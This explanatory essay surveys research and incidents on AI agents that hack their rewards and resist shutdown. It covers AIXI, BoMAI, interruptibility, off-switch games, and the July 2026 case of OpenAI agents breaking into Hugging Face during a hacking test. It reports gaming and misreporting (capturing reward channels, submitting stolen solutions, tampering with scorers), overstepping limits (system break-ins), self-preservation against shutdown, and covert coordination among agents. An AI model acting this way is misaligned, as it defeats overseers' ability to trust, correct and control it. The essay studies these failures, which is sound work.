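In the model, the agent knows how likely overseers are to catch it and how likely it is to defeat them. A designer might instead try to control the agent's beliefs. The extreme case is the dogmatic prior, mentioned earlier as an obstacle to exploration. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable policy that doesn't do too badly, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

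The prior combines an ordinary universal mixture with a second model that gives the same observations and rewards as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first departure, the second model gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The designer picks a small number $\varepsilon$ and weights the ordinary mixture and the second model in the ratio $\varepsilon$ to 1.

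With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent starts with a probability of about 95% that disobedience leads to hell. This probability doesn't change while the agent obeys, because both pictures make the same predictions about obedience. Departing from the policy can bring reward only if the ordinary picture is right, so its expected reward is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects more than 0.05 from obedience.

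This belief restrains the agent better than any real control the overseers have, because it makes both hacking and attacking look nearly worthless. It works even if the overseers have no guards and no off switch, so the agent's obedience is not evidence that they have any power over it.

But this fear doesn't deter an agent that expects almost nothing from obedience, since it has little to lose. Overseers could cause this by announcing that they will retire the machine tomorrow, and the fear would then stop working just when they wanted the agent to accept a permanent shutdown. Leike and Hutter note that no threat of hell can deter an agent with a horizon of one step. In the model above, this corresponds to $g = 0$, where hacking is worth 1 whatever the risk of being caught afterwards.

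A single exception could also refute the hell hypothesis. If a fault made AIXI take a forbidden action and a reward still arrived, AIXI would learn that at least one departure was safe and go back to its ordinary expectations.

The main drawback is that the threat deters the agent from every departure from its set policy, including improvements. Leike and Hutter describe a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit. A policy that predicts only every third bit correctly earns an average of 1/3, less than the 1/2 that random guessing would earn, but a dogmatic AIXI would never abandon it. To get good work from such an agent, a designer would have to write a program that already did the job well, and could then run that program instead. Leike and Hutter present the result as a defect in the theory of AIXI, not as a safety measure, and they call the universal machines behind such priors unnatural.

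### Giving the agent something to lose

Overseers can also make cooperation more attractive. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, notes that an AI with unwanted goals has little to lose by rebelling, because people will modify it or shut it down if it pursues those goals openly. The paper proposes paying AIs for their service, in money or computing time that they can spend largely as they like. An AI that rebelled and failed would lose all future payments.

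How much people would have to offer an AI to keep it in line depends on its attitude to risk. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its main example is an AI that values a wealth of $x$ dollars at $1-e^{-0.01x}$, which never exceeds 1.

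Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay. Rebellion is worth 0.5, and an offer of x dollars is worth $0.51(1-e^{-0.01x})$, so $394 is enough to make the AI cooperate. For an AI that is 10,000 times less averse to risk, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks a powerful AI's labour could still justify.

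Before AIXI hacks its reward channel, overseers can motivate it by offering reward, which they can supply without giving anything up. Forethought advises against using reward this way because a trained AI might care about other things too, but AIXI cares only about its reward. After the hack, this offer no longer works because AIXI already gives itself the maximum. Overseers can then offer only safety, by promising to leave the hacked machine running.

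Such an amnesty could prevent an attack. Suppose an agent with $g = 0.99$ has a 70% chance of defeating its overseers. It would attack if hacking carried a risk of 0.1 per step, but not if the overseers reduced the risk to 0.001, because hacking would then be worth 0.91, compared with 0.7 for attacking. The agent would also have to think the overseers were at least about 74% likely to honor the amnesty. A more patient agent, with $g = 0.9999$, would attack unless the risk were below about one in 23,000 per step. The overseers would avoid an attack, but they would get no work from the agent and would have to keep paying for its electricity.

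Payment, like the other levers, is weaker when the agent is strong. Under Forethought's assumptions, a deal is possible only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so an AI that is almost sure to win will refuse any offer. The AI may also distrust its payers, who control most of what it sees and may have made fake offers before. Paying it could give it the means to rebel, though Forethought argues that small sums would add little to the power such AIs will have anyway. An overly risk-averse AI might also prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to working for a larger but less certain payment.

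Developers also don't know whether the training would work. They can test an AI's choices on bets of $100,000, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. However, those experiments used today's models, which could not actually take over.

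Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, would give the promise legal force. They argue that under present law humans and AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They would let AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. Mohseni replies that such rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the agreement, and that the gains from trade disappear once the AI no longer needs people. A hacked AIXI might reach that point early, since it would trade only to keep one machine running.

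### Detection, bluff, rivals and learning

The model treats an attack as a single event, but most attacks take preparation that overseers might notice. Suppose a fully prepared agent has a 70% chance of success, but preparation takes ten steps and overseers have a 5% chance of discovering it at each one. The agent then gets to attack only 60% of the time, which lowers its overall chance of success to 0.42 and makes honest work, at 0.6, the better option. Monitoring can therefore prevent attacks as well as hacking, if it detects preparations as well as tampering with the reward channel.

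Both sides may also bluff. Overseers can exaggerate how closely they watch, and an agent can threaten damage it couldn't do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses giving AI agents the ability to bind themselves to a course of action. This could make their promises credible, but also their threats and attempts at extortion. Several parties might also rush to make incompatible commitments. For instance, overseers might set up an automatic shutdown for any machine that hacks its rewards, while the machine arranges for a shutdown to trigger serious damage. A single false alarm could then set off both the shutdown and the damage, even though each side made its threat to avoid a conflict.

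With several agents, some can monitor the others. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, so variants that share with people are at a disadvantage unless monitors punish selfish variants that don't share. Suppose sharing variants leave 20% of their resources to people, and monitors catch half of the selfish variants and confiscate 60% of those variants' resources. The expected penalty is 30%, which is more than the 20% that selfish variants keep by not sharing, so they die out while they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same population, they become less reliable as selfish variants spread. Once more than a third of the population is selfish, the selfish variants take over.

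Finally, AIXI would have to learn the shutdown risk, and uncertainty about it makes hacking more attractive. Suppose that $g = 0.99$ and the agent thinks its overseers are equally likely to be strict, with a risk of 0.1 per step, or lax, with a risk of 0.001. Hacking is worth 0.09 under strict overseers and 0.91 under lax ones, or 0.50 on average. If the agent knew that the risk was 0.0505, the average of the two, hacking would be worth only 0.17. The possibility of lax overseers raises the value of hacking more than the possibility of strict ones lowers it. Overseers will therefore deter the agent less if they leave it unsure how strict they are than if they make the same average risk known.

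## Agents designed to accept being stopped

An agent that loses reward when people switch it off will obey, hide or fight, depending on its chances of success. Designers could instead try to build an agent that does not care whether people stop it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, says such an agent would have to shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

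Thornley proves three theorems about why such agents are difficult to design. Roughly, an agent that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. A patient agent will also give something up now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. An AIXI that controlled its own reward would want the button left unpressed if it counted shutdown as a loss, while an AIXI with only negative rewards would want somebody to press it.

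The theorems hold only under certain conditions, so a safe design has to violate at least one of those conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no violation that would clearly help and that designers could clearly train into a useful agent. The design closest to AIXI makes the agent impatient.

### A myopic agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues call their variant of AIXI BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is myopic because it counts only the rewards within the current episode, a limited number of steps with a human operator in a sealed room. In each step, BoMAI prints a message on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0.

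Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, or 60 in all. After 40 steps, BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and start a process that eventually takes over the world. It would have collected 24 by then and would get 0 for the other 60 steps. The takeover might bring a million rewards of 1 in later episodes, but BoMAI's total for this one would still be 24. This cut-off leaves the agent no interest in anything after the episode, while every step within the episode counts in full. A steep discount would still leave it some slight interest in the distant future.

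BoMAI maximises only the total reward it receives within an episode, so it has no reason to resist being unplugged, scrapped or defunded afterwards. For the same reason, overseers can't influence it during an episode by threatening to do any of these things later.

The reasoning fails if a signal can leave the room while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues therefore put the operator in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass box and another between the concrete boxes. The outer concrete box has a Faraday cage to block radio waves. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford this.

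### Leaving exploration to a mentor

BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and an agent that explores for itself may have to try something disastrous to find out what it does. BoMAI leaves exploration to a second person, the mentor, who chooses all the messages in some episodes. At the start of each episode, BoMAI works out how much it expects to learn about the world and about the mentor's way of acting if the mentor takes over. This is the expected information gain, $\mathrm{IG}$. The mentor then takes over with probability

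$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer picks.

BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. From this Cohen and colleagues prove that if you square the mentor's probability of running each episode and add up the squares over all episodes, the expected total is finite. For example, the probability could be $1/i$ in episode $i$, in which case the mentor would run about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and about 14 of the first million. They also prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the true world and how the mentor really acts. They expect it to do far better than the mentor, but they call this speculation.

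These theorems give no useful timetable. The bound on the total is $\eta$ times the entropy of BoMAI's prior (a measure of its initial uncertainty), divided by the product of the prior probabilities of the true world and of the mentor's way of acting. If both probabilities were one in a million, the bound would be a trillion times $\eta$ times the entropy.

### The reward in the memory cell

The argument so far concerns which actions would actually bring BoMAI reward, but BoMAI chooses actions based on which ones it believes will bring reward. After an episode, its rewards are still stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change. BoMAI might consider tricking the operator into starting something outside that later overwrites a memory cell. The reward could be the number the operator typed or whatever number the cell ends up holding. Ordinary operation is consistent with both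 hypotheses, as with the box and the camera, and making the walls thicker doesn't change that.

Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior, the starting weights BoMAI gives its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program with two areas of working memory. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The other is available during an episode, but each extra cell multiplies the program's starting weight by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can postpone its calculations about that world until the episode is over, when memory use isn't penalised. A program that makes current rewards depend on outside events has to follow those events during the episode, so it needs more of the penalised memory. With $\beta = 0.5$, 30 extra cells reduce its starting weight to about a billionth of what it would otherwise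 be, and it can't make up the difference while both programs predict equally well.

A world-model is "benign" if its rewards for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true world. They call this the Space Requirements Assumption. BoMAI plans with only the model it finds most probable, so a benign model only has to be more probable than the others. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

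The theorem doesn't tell a designer how small to make $\beta$. A smaller value also penalises the true model more if that model needs a lot of memory, so BoMAI would probably take longer to learn. An earlier version of the prior penalised computing time, but a critic pointed out that a program could calculate its predictions for the first $N$ episodes in advance and then look them up, which would make the penalty useless for a very long time. BoMAI's designer conceded the point, and the 2021 version penalises memory.

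To examine the assumption, Cohen and colleagues used the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a public list of programs that perform small simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. They compared the width of its widest layer, a rough measure of memory, with the number of variables that describe the task.

| Task | Variables | Width of network |
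|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill | 2 | 20 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 64 |
| Walking on two legs | 24 | 400 |
| Walking on two legs over obstacles | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally had wider networks, as expected if the assumption is true. But the networks for the two walking tasks differ fourfold in width even though the tasks have the same number of variables, and the widths partly reflect programmers' choices. The networks were also built to perform tasks, whereas the assumption is about models that predict a world. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter, and they suggest next testing whether a model needs more memory when its environment contains everything in a smaller one plus something else.

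Even if the assumption is true, the theorem describes only how BoMAI eventually behaves. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would be safe much earlier. In episodes that the mentor runs, people could open the door early to teach BoMAI that its rewards stop when the door opens. It could learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on BoMAI learning about the door first.

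### What BoMAI could do to its operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2020 version of the work, claims that BoMAI would keep accomplishing whatever task people wanted "even if it became omniscient". A critic offered a counterexample in which the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to answer no, because its reward stops if the operator leaves for the hospital.

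The designer accepted that the claim covers only tasks the operator can reward without leaving the room. A cancer researcher who asked BoMAI for a research proposal would therefore get the one that looked most convincing in the room, which might not work. The researcher could test it outside and come back better informed, but each round might take years.

BoMAI might also find it easier to influence the operator than to do the task. It could try something like hypnosis, or argue for a worldview in which machines deserve generous rewards. One critic concluded that BoMAI will never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. The designer replied that this failure would not be catastrophic, so people could adjust the arrangement and try again. A second person could watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of undue influence. Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in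 which two agents argue opposite sides of a question in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before they finish.

The critics still worried that an idea persuasive enough to win over the operator might spread after the operator left. Trying again after every failure would also give a dangerous idea more chances to turn up. The proof doesn't exclude this risk, but it is smaller than the risk from an agent that plans to take over, because BoMAI gains nothing from damage outside and so has no reason to select for ideas that cause it.

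BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator rewarded it. Cohen and colleagues think the threat would be weak, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could simply do nothing there.

Suppose BoMAI has won over its operator by step 20 and receives a reward of 1 in every later step. It has captured its reward channel, but it gains nothing from power in the outside world or from running after the episode ends at step 100. If the operator wants to leave at step 30, however, BoMAI would lose 70 in reward, so it would try to talk the operator into staying. BoMAI could therefore resist an emergency stop in the middle of an episode just as AIXI would, although only through text.

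The design is much less secure if the agent gains control of the hardware, because the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. If BoMAI could alter the program that decides when an episode ends, or affect the outside world while the door is shut, the theorem would no longer apply.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Stuart Armstrong and Orseau, who also co-wrote the delusion-box paper, looked for an agent that people could interrupt while it worked. An interruption is a signal from outside that temporarily replaces the agent's chosen actions with others, such as walking back to base, rather than switching it off. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if no interruptions were coming, and so doesn't learn to avoid or seek them.

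Whether a learning algorithm qualifies depends on how it updates its estimates. For example, a robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 6, or go outside and load a box in the next step for a reward of 10. Its discount factor is 0.9. On half of its trips, people take control as soon as it is outside and bring it back in, for a reward of 0.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values going out by the best action available in the next step, so its estimate is 0.9 × 10 = 9 however often people interrupt. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes, including a forced one. Its estimate is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the Sarsa robot will stay indoors. If it could disable the override at a loss of 1, going out would be worth 8, so it would learn to disable the override and go out. The Q-learning robot has no such reason to disable the override, since doing so would reduce its estimate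 from 9 to 8.

Q-learning is already safely interruptible, as long as interruptions leave it enough chances to try its other actions. Sarsa needs a small change: it must be updated with the action the agent would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that designers can make an ideal, uncomputable agent safely interruptible in deterministic computable worlds. That agent has to keep exploring, which ordinary AIXI may fail to do.

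The drawback is that the agent learns nothing from the interruptions. If people keep fetching the robot because rain damages it, and the damage doesn't show up in its rewards, it will keep going out in the rain.

After a Q-learning agent had captured its reward channel, people could still override its actions. They could even make it repair the channel with its own arms, and it wouldn't learn to guard against this, because it values the hacked state as if it will always choose its own next action there. Once they stopped overriding it, it would hack the channel again. But if technicians repaired the channel themselves, the agent would treat the loss of reward like any other event in its environment and learn to prevent it. Cutting the power doesn't override an action either, so the guarantee that the agent won't learn to resist doesn't cover a permanent shutdown.

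Safe interruptibility also depends on the agent not treating the override as a fact about the world. Wyeth and Hutter's hardened AIXI treats it as one when its arm does something it didn't choose, so the change that lets AIXI learn about damage to its hardware would tend to undo safe interruptibility.

### Reward as evidence of a goal

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed the agent mentioned earlier that learns a utility function from its rewards. The agent assumes that each reward indicates the value of the current state of the world, so if it receives a reward of 1 at the end of a chess game, it takes this as evidence that the final position is good.

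Treating reward as evidence of what is valuable does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the view that losing at chess is worth −1 and 1/3 to the view that it is worth +1, while a neutral result is worth 0 on both views. The agent could lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. Because a reward of 1 is impossible on the first view, it would conclude that losing is good, so it expects a value of 1 from this plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action just as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

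They therefore restrict which actions it may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent makes two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive the signal $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the state's real value, given its beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree. With a jammed sensor, it is certain to receive 1 after losing, but it gives only a probability of 1/3 to losing being worth 1, so it may not jam the sensor. For the permitted actions, the expected value becomes

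$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

where $u$ runs over the possible utility functions. The reward signal has dropped out. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy world with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state where a faulty sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent stayed within its permitted states, which under most settings were only those with an accurate sensor. Setting up the second prediction, however, required the designers to supply two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

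The restriction is meant to stop the agent from taking control of its reward channel. It provides little protection if another person or an accident jams the sensor. Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent always has at least one permitted action, but there might be none if the sensor is stuck at 1. If the agent kept learning from the false signal, it would learn the wrong goal.

The design also doesn't make the agent accept being switched off. An agent whose goal is to win at chess can't win while it is off, so it has as much reason to protect itself as before. Everitt and Hutter list the agent's willingness to accept correction among the problems they leave open.

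### An agent unsure whether people want its plan

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to derive this willingness from the agent's uncertainty about what people want. In their off-switch game, an agent can carry out a plan, drop it, or propose it to a human, who either approves it or switches the agent off. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know what that is.

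Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, which is then worth 30 to her on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

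Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human approves exactly those plans that do no harm, the agent never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if it thinks the plan could either help or hurt. But the advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If Rob thought the hotel was worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, booking at once would be worth 40 and asking first would be worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking would fall from 8 to 0.5.

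An advantage this small is easily lost. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading because Rob mishears her, she lies, or she doesn't know what she wants. If the probability of a wrong answer is $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$ to the confident Rob, so he stops deferring once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Asking is worth $18 - 26\varepsilon$ to the less confident Rob, so he would defer until $\varepsilon$ reached about 31%.

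Rob might still be willing to listen, but that would not give Alice control. If the error rate is 2% and Alice refuses, the confident Rob thinks there is still a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking it anyway then has an expected value of about 2.8, which is better than 0.

Neth also objects that some agents would choose not to learn Alice's preferences. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information because it could be misleading. Even an agent that maximises expected value can have reason to refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, and perfect revision is generally too hard to compute. Designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, but Neth points out that they would now have to get the agent's initial beliefs about people right, which is presumably as hard.

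### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

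| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This works because legacy code can do little harm, and the human now knows that any code the assistant asks about is modern. Even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing, the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

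Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less when the human is better informed. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit, but runs one of its two types of code without asking when the human can see the full version number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so the human is better off by the game's measure. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make the assistant ask less often.

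If the human knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always defer without loss, and if the agent knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. An agent much better informed than its overseers would be close to the second case, so it would have little reason in this game to leave them the final decision.

Rob would gain nothing by capturing the reward channel, because the game defines his payoff as Alice's. AIXI's payoff is its own reward, so the argument for deferring doesn't apply to it. Suppose a hacked AIXI expects 1,000 more cycles of full reward and thinks there is a 10% chance that its overseers would refuse to let it continue. If it counts being off as 0, it expects the equivalent of 900 cycles of full reward if it asks them and 1,000 if it carries on without asking. Even if it is very unsure what its overseers want, nothing it could learn from their answer would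 make being switched off the better outcome.

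## Experiments and incidents with working systems

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019), Majha, Sarkar and Zagami put small approximations of AIXI into simple simulated worlds and gave them a chance to take over their own rewards. They used AIXIjs, a free simulation program whose agent, like MC-AIXI, plans by sampling possible futures.

The agent moves around a square grid between 7 and 20 tiles wide. The grid contains a dispenser that gives a high reward with a fixed probability when the agent steps on it. Each move slightly reduces the agent's reward, and bumping into a wall reduces it more. The agent starts with full information about the layout, except for the dispenser's position. One tile is blue, and stepping on it changes the agent's rewards or observations from then on. AIXIjs already included one version of this tile, and Majha and colleagues added three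 more.

| What the blue tile replaces | Effect from then on |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | The agent receives the largest possible number wherever it goes |
| The reward function | Every state of the world counts as worth the maximum |
| The observations | The agent always sees itself surrounded by dispensers |
| The observation function | Every tile looks like one with a dispenser |

The agents used the blue tile in all four versions. An agent with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but agents that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. (Majha and colleagues give no success rates.)

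Faking observations helps only an agent whose reward depends on them. Majha and colleagues argue that an agent whose reward came directly from the state of the world would leave its observations alone and tamper only with the reward. They also discuss, but did not simulate, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how tidy it believes the room is. This robot would gain nothing by blocking its view, but it might edit the belief in its memory or the routine that updates the belief.

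The experimenters put the shortcut in the grid, much as Ring and Orseau assumed a delusion box. The simulations therefore show that a planner will take a shortcut within its reach, but not that it would discover one in a real machine. The grid also contains no one who could switch the agent off.

If it did, an agent as short-sighted as MC-AIXI could find a blue tile eight steps away but not foresee a shutdown twenty steps later, so it could take risks that AIXI would avoid.

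Whether the threat of shutdown deters an agent also depends on the size of the hacked reward. In the original version, the tile sets the reward to the largest whole number that the programming language JavaScript can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. If the dispenser gave a reward of 100 in each of 1,000 steps, the agent would collect 100,000 without hacking. A single hacked step would bring a hundred billion times as much, so the threat of being switched off afterwards would not deter it. AIXI's reward per cycle has a fixed maximum, which rules out such a disproportionate reward.

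### What reward teaches a language model

AIXI pursues reward by definition. Developers of a language model use reward during training to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This makes behaviour that earned reward more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the finished model pursue reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known video-game example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Programmers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Reward shaped its behaviour, but neither reward nor the coin became its goal.

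It is hard to tell from a language model's behaviour whether it has learned to pursue reward, because as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts exactly like one that pursues the task itself. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained a model further on artificial documents so that it came to believe the grader rewarded something that users or developers did not want. They then measured how often the model followed the grader's preference and how often it followed that of the users or developers.

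They applied this method to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. According to the abstract in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, these versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. This is the best evidence here that reward training can push a model towards a motive like AIXI's. But AIXI would side with the grader whenever that brought more reward, while these models did so often but not always. Siding with a grader also falls far short of taking control of one, and safety training might have changed the result.

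Even a model that does pursue reward may not plan as far ahead as AIXI. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode. Like BoMAI, such an AI would be indifferent to a shutdown after the episode. The essay also warns that similar motives are about as plausible and carry different risks.

OpenAI found more direct examples of training that rewarded tampering when it searched its training records in the summer of 2026. One agent had to recreate a software library by observing how a hidden copy responded to test inputs. OpenAI reports that the agent gained access to the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and received a positive reward. Another agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, although the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed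 the time and also received a positive reward. OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of probing both became more common over training that contributed to one of its research models.

Such a model may learn tampering as a habit, as the agent in the video game learned to run to the right. If so, it might tamper even when tampering brings no reward, and a threat to its future rewards might not stop it.

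*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models for self-preservation, among other tendencies, in simulated settings with some outside safeguards disabled. Such tests are hard to interpret if the instructions conflict. A model told both to finish a job and to accept being switched off may resist shutdown to preserve itself, or because it gives more weight to the instruction about the job. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by stating clearly which instruction takes priority and checking whether the resistance stops.

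### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case of tampering occurred outside any simulation in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to its publicly available model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. About 5% ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol.

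The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. An agent has to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow the attack. OpenAI says there are 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that none of its models has ever solved. Yet 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

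The agents were not meant to communicate, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 later took part in the attack.

Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. METR understands that they could have passed by submitting it. They did not submit it because they had read a paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

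An imaginary inspection deterred the agents from the easy form of cheating, but it also made them want to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, which would be far more harmful. The strict overseers in the earlier model had a similar effect on a strong agent. The comparison is loose, because the agents feared a failing score and not a shutdown, but it shows that fear of being caught can lead an agent to misbehave in a different way instead of stopping it.

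METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that they attacked Hugging Face for several reasons. An agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
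| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR estimated that about 60% of them acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's interpretation fits the circumstances better, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But its figures are uncertain, since GPT‑5.6 Sol did the classification and METR had no time to check it in detail. GPT‑5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read.

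If METR is right, the agents were trying to control how people's judgement of their work became a score. This resembles an attack on a reward channel, but the agents would never have seen the result, because the scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the agent's run. AIXI gives no value to a score that arrives after its last cycle, so it would not have worked for days to obtain one. These agents had a reason to keep running until they submitted, but they could succeed only by ending their run.

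OpenAI also tested how much the models' behaviour depended on their instructions, using a new evaluation that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate of these break-ins could fall by a factor of more than 100. The finding is preliminary and comes from the company that sells those products. It could mean that the models obey clear limits, or that the instructions make them expect a worse score for breaking out. In either case, their behaviour seems to have changed more than one would expect if breaking into other systems were their settled aim.

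### Agents with little to lose

Some of the agents risked their own tasks to benefit others, which AIXI would never do. METR describes experiments in which an agent might crash its own run or destroy the target it needed so that the other agents could learn how the test worked. A leading agent appointed recruiters to look for volunteers with little computing budget left. One volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

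Many volunteers thought they had already lost because they believed the scorer would fail any agent that had seen the flag improperly, even if it later found the flag by the intended method. One of them still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." By contrast, another agent had invented a way to send the others information about the scorer after it submitted, but deleted it minutes before the end because it might spoil the agent's own result.

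Agents in a hopeless position volunteer more readily because they give up less. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of success, and success would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents. The experiment is worth 0.3 expected passes to the group. An agent with a 2% chance of passing would give up that chance if it valued another agent's pass at more than about 7% of its own, while an agent with a 50% chance would have to value other agents' passes more than its own.

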